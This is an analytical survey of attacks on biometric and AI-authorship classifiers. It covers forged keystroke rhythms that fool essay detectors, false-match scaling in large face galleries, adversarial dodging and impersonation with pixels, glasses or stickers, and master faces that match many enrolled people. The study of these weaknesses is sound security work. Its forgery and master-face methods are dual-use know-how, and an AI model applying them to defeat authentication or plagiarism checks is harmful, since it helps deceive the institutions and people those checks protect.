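A verifier might stop forged rhythms by first checking whether a human is typing. Researchers have proposed a similar check for student essays, on the theory that text from a chatbot lacks a natural typing rhythm. *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (Condrey, 2026) tested such detectors using logistic regression, a random forest, gradient boosting, an RBF support vector machine and a neural network. None of the detectors was used to identify who was typing, so the results do not rank the model families for biometric identification.

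The classifiers used seven summaries of the intervals between key presses. The most important was the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation σ divided by the mean μ:

δ = σ / μ

Intervals of 100, 150 and 350 milliseconds have a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of about 108, so δ, the standard deviation divided by the mean, is 0.54. The average δ was 0.99 for the 13,000 human sessions and 0.15 for the 5,000 simulated sessions of simple automation. The two groups did not overlap, and all five classifiers separated them perfectly.

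Condrey then forged more natural rhythms in three ways. The simplest drew each interval at random from a collection of human intervals. The second matched the human mean and standard deviation and adjusted each interval for the pair of keys. The third trained an LSTM on 5,000 human sessions to generate the next interval from the previous ones. Every classifier accepted at least 99.8% of the forgeries as human, with an average confidence above 99%.

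The perfect scores had shown only that the classifiers could recognise very regular typing. Each kind of forgery differed strongly from human typing on three or four of the seven features, but the classifiers had never trained on forgeries, so they had not learned to use those differences to detect them.

Raising the threshold on δ alone works poorly. A threshold of 0.27 rejects almost no human sessions but stops no forgeries. Raising it to 0.80 rejects 16.3% of human sessions and still accepts 59% of the LSTM's forgeries.

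### Training on forgeries

Training on forgeries works much better if the detector was trained on the attacker's forgery method. Lotto, Marchiori and Conti (2026), in *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk*, studied USB devices that pose as keyboards and type malicious commands. They tested a random forest, a support vector machine and three kinds of neural network, using only hold and flight times as input. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random human session as more human than a random forgery, so guessing scores 0.5. With 70 keystrokes, the random forest scored above 0.9 against every forgery method it was trained on.

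The random forest often performed worse when the forgery method changed. When trained on forgeries from a generative adversarial network, it did not reliably recognise simpler ones. Training on a mixture of four methods raised its score above 0.9 for most of them, but it scored only 0.714 on forgeries that reused real pairs of hold and flight times, which were not in the mixture. It scored 0.712 on forgeries from another simple method, even though that method had supplied a fifth of the forgeries in training. Lotto and colleagues conclude that the variety of forgeries in training matters more than the complexity of the detector, although their tests across methods used the random forest.

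### When the timings do not contain the answer

Training on forgeries can't solve a different problem that Condrey describes, in which a student copies out a chatbot's essay by hand. The rhythm is then genuinely human. Let τ be the timings, s the text and M the typist's motor habits. If copying and composing produce the same timings,

P(τ | s, M, composed) = P(τ | s, M, copied)

then any classifier f gives the same range of answers in both cases. Its output contains no information about the origin of the text:

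I(f(τ); origin | s, M) = 0

A support vector machine, a forest and a neural network all fail here because a classifier can only use information that its features contain.

The assumption is not quite true, since people pause more when they compose. Condrey calculates that the best possible classifier would be wrong 26% of the time when people copy fixed phrases and 47% of the time with free text. These figures use δ alone, so a classifier with more features might do better. In the only test with essays written by a language model, all 34 copied sessions passed the usual threshold.

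In verifying identity, too, if a program reproduced the full distribution of a victim's timings, no classifier could reject the forgeries more often than it rejected the victim, so the system would need another source of information. Habib and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 20 people in which forgeries based on population statistics produced equal error rates of 31.5% to 50.6% when the system used typing alone. Adding data from the phone's motion sensors lowered these rates to between 0.2% and 14.9%, though an attacker with recordings of the victim's movements might do better.

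## Identification as the number of enrolled people grows

A phone usually has one enrolled owner, while a police search may cover millions of people. Each added person gives a stranger another chance to match somebody by mistake, so having many people enrolled helps an attacker who doesn't care whose identity they get. It does not help an attacker who wants to pass as one particular person, and may make that harder. Much of this rests on calculation and on tests with ordinary photographs, because few experiments have attacked a system while varying the number of people enrolled.

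### What each classifier needs for N people

A support vector machine separates two classes, so identifying one of N people requires many machines. One design trains a machine for each person, with everybody else as negative examples, and returns the person whose machine gives the highest score. Another trains a machine for every pair of people and returns the person chosen by the most machines. The second design needs N(N − 1)/2 machines, which is 1,225 for 50 people and 499,500 for 1,000.

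A single forest can cover everyone, with each tree voting for one person. Each leaf holds a vote for one person, so a tree that can identify any of 1,000 people needs at least 1,000 leaves, and some samples must pass through at least ten splits. The votes also spread more thinly as the gallery grows. A forest of 500 trees can vote for at most 500 people on any one sample, so in a gallery of a million nearly everyone scores zero. A fixed vote threshold therefore becomes stricter. The 20% threshold in the 55-person activity test was 11 times an even share of the votes, but with 1,000 people it would be 200 times.

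A neural network used as the final classifier has one output per enrolled person, each with its own weights. A system that compares embeddings instead stores one embedding per person and looks for the closest match.

| Design | What it needs for N people | For 1,000 people | Adding one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One support vector machine per person | N machines | 1,000 | Train one machine, and retrain the others if they are to learn to reject the newcomer |
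| One support vector machine per pair | N(N − 1)/2 machines | 499,500 | Train N more machines |
| Single forest | At least N leaves in a tree that can name everyone | 1,000 leaves per tree | Regrow the trees |
| Network with one output per person | N × d weights in the last layer | 512,000 if d = 512 | Add an output and train again |
| Embeddings and distances | N × d stored numbers | 512,000 if d = 512 | Compute and store one embedding |

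The last two designs store the same number of values, but only comparing embeddings needs no training when someone enrols, which is a large advantage for a border agency that adds people every day. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) accordingly describes a gallery as templates computed from photographs, together with information such as names. Experiments that compare support vector machines, forests and networks as final classifiers are therefore mainly relevant to small galleries and to systems with a separate model for each user.

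### The chance of a false match

Suppose a system compares a stranger's face with each of N enrolled people, and each comparison has a chance f of a false match. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that none of them matches is (1 − f)ᴺ, so

P(some false match) = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

If f is one in a million, this chance is about 0.1% for 1,000 people, 1% for 10,000, 9.5% for 100,000 and 63% for a million. To lower it to 0.1% for a million people, the operator would have to raise the threshold until f was about one in a billion.

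The comparisons are not independent, because they all involve the same stranger, and some faces match other people more easily than others. Suppose half of all strangers never match anyone, while the other half match at twice the average rate. The average f is still one in a million, but the chance that a random stranger matches somebody in a gallery of a million falls from 63% to 43%, because the false matches are concentrated among fewer strangers. For a stranger from the second half, the chance is 86%. An attacker who can choose or construct such a face will succeed more often than the formula predicts from the average f.

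The people in the gallery are not independent either. The gallery may include the stranger's brother or twin, or the stranger under another name. The formula also assumes that the software compares the stranger with each person separately and does not adjust the scores, but some search software works differently.

### Searches among 12 million people

NIST has tested one-to-many face recognition on a far larger scale than any of the attack studies. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, report results for galleries of 640,000 to 12 million people. NIST ran the developers' finished software on photographs that the developers had never seen. The results describe systems as of early 2021, and the developers attributed their recent gains to deep neural networks.

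With good portraits and 12 million people enrolled, the best software failed to rank the right person first in about 0.1% of searches for an enrolled person. This figure is relevant to investigations in which a human examiner reviews the candidates, because the software doesn't have to decide whether the best candidate is close enough. An automatic system has to reject candidates below a similarity threshold, so it misses more enrolled people. When Grother and colleagues set the threshold so that only one in 1,000 searches for unenrolled people returned any name, the two best algorithms missed between 3% and 5% of enrolled people, and all the others missed more than 8%.

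The required thresholds are very strict. Grother and colleagues calculate that, if one search in 400 returns a false match among 12 million people, a single comparison has a false match rate of about one in 5 billion. From that rate, we can estimate that at the same threshold about one search in 7,500 would return a false match in a gallery of 640,000 people, one in 1,600 with 3 million and one in 800 with 6 million. But some of the tested algorithms automatically adjust their scores to the size of the gallery, so their actual rates may not follow this pattern.

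Misses rose only slowly with gallery size. For every algorithm, growth to 12 million people increased misses considerably less than ageing did, which Grother and colleagues measured with photographs taken up to 18 years apart. This makes sense if most genuine matches score far higher than any stranger's photograph. Suppose an old photograph matches its owner so poorly that one stranger in 100 million would score higher. The chance that a stranger outranks the owner is then about 0.6% in a gallery of 640,000 people and 11% in one of 12 million. For a good recent photograph, the chance is close to zero in both.

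Poor photographs caused far more errors than large galleries did. Pictures from kiosks often cut off part of the face or showed people looking down, and even the more accurate algorithms often had error rates above 20% on them.

NIST still runs this test, now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which sells face recognition software, announced in August 2026 that it had come first in the search among 12 million people. It also reported over 40% fewer errors than its own 2025 entry in searches of visa photographs at borders.

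These evaluations use ordinary photographs without computed manipulations. A low error rate among 12 million people therefore shows that a network tells people apart well in such photographs, but a white-box attacker may still be able to change its decision by shifting pixels a few brightness levels.

### Simulated users and random inputs

Most attack studies keep the number of people fixed, as in the 50-person face login and the 55-person activity test. Yuan and colleagues attacked image classifiers with 10 to 1,000 classes, but the datasets changed too. Zhao and colleagues ran a more controlled test in their study of random inputs. They simulated between 25 and 150 users with 50 features each, trained the same four types of classifier for each user, and repeated the experiment 50 times.

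As the number of users rose, false accepts increased slightly and the acceptance region shrank slightly for all four classifiers. With more users, it is more likely that two of them resemble each other, which explains the extra false accepts. The additional users also spread the impostor examples over more of the feature space, so the classifier learns to reject more of it.

Both effects may have been small partly because the researchers again trained on equal numbers of genuine and impostor samples. If a user has 300 genuine samples, each of the other users contributes about 12 impostor samples in a group of 25, but only two in a group of 150. Adding users therefore made the impostor samples more varied but not more numerous. The simulated features also followed simple bell curves, so the result may not hold for real faces or voices.

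The simulation measured verification, in which the attacker must fool one particular user's classifier. A system is easier to attack if it accepts anyone whom at least one classifier recognises. Suppose each user's acceptance region covers 1% of the feature space and the regions are independent. A random input then matches somebody 1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 22% of the time with 25 users and 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 78% with 150. If all the classifiers accept the same empty region of the space instead, the chance stays at 1%, but an input from that region matches every account.

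A closed-set classifier always returns exactly one name, so the regions of its N people divide up the entire feature space:

Vol(A₁) + Vol(A₂) + … + Vol(A_N) = 1

The average region is therefore exactly 1/N, or 2% for 50 people and 0.1% for 1,000. Zhao and colleagues expected regions to shrink in proportion to the number of classes, but they did not test this on real data and warned that some users might still have large regions. The division can be very uneven. In the 50-person face login, the support vector machine assigned every attacker's random pictures to the same person. An attacker who will accept any enrolled name succeeds every time, however many people are enrolled.

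### How more people change the smallest manipulation

For a linear classifier, we can calculate how additional people affect an attacker who knows the whole model. Let the score of person k be s_k = w_k · x + b_k, and let the system return the person with the highest score. A sample from person y gets a different answer as soon as any rival catches up. By the same reasoning as for the distance to a flat boundary, the smallest change that achieves this is

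min over k ≠ y of (s_y − s_k) / ‖w_y − w_k‖

Suppose a sample from person 1 has the features (2, 1), and all the constants b_k are zero.

| Person | Weights | Score | Change needed to catch up with person 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | 8 | – |
| 2 | (0, 3) | 3 | 5/5 = 1 |
| 3 | (1, 4) | 6 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| 4 | (1, −4) | −2 | 10/5 = 2 |

If only persons 1 and 2 are enrolled, an attacker who wants to avoid recognition as person 1 has to move the features by at least 1. Enrolling person 3 reduces this minimum to 0.4, and enrolling person 4 does not change it. Enrolling more people can never raise the minimum, so dodging in a closed set never becomes harder.

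Impersonation, by contrast, can only get harder as more people are enrolled, because each new person can shrink but never enlarge the region of feature space where the system returns the target. Suppose person 1 wants the system to return person 2. With two people enrolled, moving the features by 1, to (1.2, 1.6), is enough, because persons 1 and 2 then tie at 4.8. But person 3 scores 7.6 at that point, so once person 3 is enrolled, the system returns person 3 instead. Person 1 then has to move the features by about 2.24, to (0, 0), for person 2 to tie with both of the others.

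The formula requires the weights to stay fixed when someone enrols. Retraining a support vector machine or a network changes them, and the margins may then grow or shrink. Comparing embeddings satisfies the requirement. If the stored embeddings all have length 1, the one closest to x in angle also has the highest product e_k · x, so each stored embedding e_k takes the place of the weights w_k.

In open-set identification, an attacker can also dodge by lowering their own score below the threshold t, which takes a change of (s_y − t)/‖w_y‖. In the example, a threshold of 6.8 makes this change (8 − 6.8)/4 = 0.3, which is smaller than the change needed to be matched to any of the three rivals, so enrolling them has no direct effect. A growing gallery can still make dodging easier indirectly, if the operator raises the threshold to control false matches. At a threshold of 6, falling below it would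 take a change of 0.5, so it would be easier to be matched to person 3, which takes 0.4. Raising the threshold to 6.8 would therefore reduce the change needed for dodging from 0.4 to 0.3.

These distances are measured in the features or the embedding. When an attacker alters a picture, the network determines how far a given change to the pixels moves the embedding. An attacker who can calculate this may bring the embedding so close to the victim's that the victim ranks first among everyone enrolled, and the size of the gallery then offers little protection.

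### Closed-set and open-set attacks

Tong and colleagues compared attacks on closed-set and open-set face recognition. Their closed-set systems identified a person from a set of 100. The open-set systems compared two pictures of the same person and accepted them as a match if their similarity was above a threshold, which was set to give a false accept rate of 0.1%. The table shows how often dodging succeeded when the attacker did not know the system's network or training data.

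| Manipulation | VGGFace, closed set | VGGFace, open set | FaceNet, closed set | FaceNet, open set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes to all pixels | 40% | 26% | 83% | 55% |
| Glasses | 23% | 79% | 13% | 54% |
| Stickers | 5% | 56% | 1% | 13% |
| Face mask | 26% | 67% | 30% | 62% |

Tong and colleagues conclude that open-set systems are more vulnerable than closed-set ones. Their results support this for the glasses, stickers and masks, but not for the pixel changes, which worked better against the closed-set systems. An object that covers part of the face may move its embedding away from those of all enrolled people. An open-set system would then reject the face because no match reaches the threshold, but a closed-set system may still pick the right person as the best match.

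The difference in pixel changes may come from the models the attacker used. The attacker had trained the models for the closed-set attacks on other pictures of the same 100 people. The open-set attacks used networks trained on different datasets, so these attacks may have transferred less well.

The results are also mixed when one manipulation must work on several faces. A single sticker pattern for 20 faces succeeded 9% of the time against the closed-set VGGFace and every time against the open-set version. A single pattern of pixel changes for five faces succeeded every time against the closed-set FaceNet but only 2% of the time against the open-set version. Tong and colleagues write that open-set systems are more vulnerable to shared manipulations of all types, but the FaceNet result contradicts this.

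The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of gallery size, because one system always had 100 people enrolled and the other always compared two pictures. It does show that being identified as a chosen person is much harder than being misidentified as anyone else. For each of the 100 people, Tong and colleagues picked another person to impersonate. When the attacker had no knowledge of the system, pixel changes produced a wrong name in 40% to 87% of cases, depending on the network, but the chosen name in only 11% to 23%. Glasses, stickers and masks produced the chosen name at most 2% of the time.

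Attackers who knew the whole system avoided most of this difficulty. Their pixel changes produced the chosen name in 87% to 100% of cases, and their objects did so in at least 50%. With 99 wrong names available, aiming for a particular one is therefore a serious obstacle mainly for attackers who have to rely on transfer.

### Faces that match many people

An attacker who doesn't need to impersonate a particular person can look for a face that matches as many people as possible. Researchers call this a master face, after earlier work on fingerprints and by analogy with a master key. *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (2021) describes a search that varies the input to a generator of realistic portraits and keeps the variants that match the most people. The search then starts again with the people whom the earlier faces did not match.

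In some cases, a single generated face matched more than 20% of the people in Labeled Faces in the Wild. According to *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022), the matching threshold had a false match rate of one in 1,000, so an average stranger's face would have matched about 0.1% of the people in the dataset. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) reports that nine faces generated by Shmelkin and colleagues together covered 43.82% of the dataset's 5,749 people. An extended study, *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022), reports a three-dimensional face that matched more than 32% of the people in another dataset.

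Master faces are possible because embeddings are not spread evenly. Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues suggest in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2021) that the faces come from dense areas of the embedding space, where many people lie close together. A single point in such an area can be within the threshold of all of them. The uneven spread is also why the formula for independent comparisons fails if f is the average stranger's false match rate. Nguyen and colleagues found that their master faces generally still matched many people in simulated attacks on the camera.

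A master face can also look like a specific real person rather than a generated average. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* describes nine altered versions of one photograph of Albert Einstein. They look almost identical to human viewers but match different groups of people.

Paik and colleagues review several follow-up studies and conclude that the original master face attacks worked only on outdated networks. Against modern networks that the attacker did not know, master faces did no better than ordinary strangers' faces. Paik and colleagues' own method partly overcomes this problem by using a purchased copy of the target's face recognition service.

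Their tests on Amazon's service show how much the purchase helps. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, five faces tailored to the service matched 0.14% of people, while five designed on a different network matched only 0.04%, about the same share as strangers' faces. With 30 attempts, the tailored faces matched 0.82% of people and those designed on the other network matched 0.47%.

These percentages are small for an attack on one account, but they add up in an identification system. Let ρ be the share of people whom at least one of the attacker's faces matches. If the enrolled people are a random sample of the same population, the chance that the attacker matches somebody is

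1 − (1 − ρ)ᴺ

Paik and colleagues derived this formula but did not test it on galleries of different sizes. The table applies the formula to their results for five attempts against Amazon's service.

| Enrolled people | Five strangers' faces | Five tailored master faces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 76% |
| 10,000 | 99% | over 99.9% |

Independence is a more reasonable assumption here than in the earlier calculation, because ρ describes a fixed set of faces rather than an average over many strangers. The assumption can still fail if the enrolled people resemble one another more than people in the test population do, as family members would.

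The formula can also be turned around to find the largest gallery that keeps the attacker's chance below a limit ξ:

N ≤ ln(1/(1 − ξ)) / ρ

With a limit of 1%, the system could enrol 20 people if the attacker used strangers' faces, but only seven if they used tailored master faces. A threshold that is reasonable for verification is therefore far too lax for a door that opens to any of several hundred employees.

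A stricter threshold makes these attacks much less likely to succeed. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, the five tailored faces matched 0.046% of the people in one dataset and 0.014% in another. With 1,000 people enrolled, the chance of matching at least one would be 37% or 13%, compared with 7% or 8% for strangers' faces. These estimates are rough because such small shares represent only a handful of matches. They also don't show how master faces would perform in a national database, where the threshold in NIST's example corresponds to a false match rate about 48,000 times lower.

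Asking for a name or an employee number before the face check turns the search back into verification. At the laxer threshold, five master faces then have a 0.14% chance of matching any one account, whether the organisation has ten employees or 10,000. As in the 50-person face login, this protects the system only if the system also limits failed attempts across accounts.
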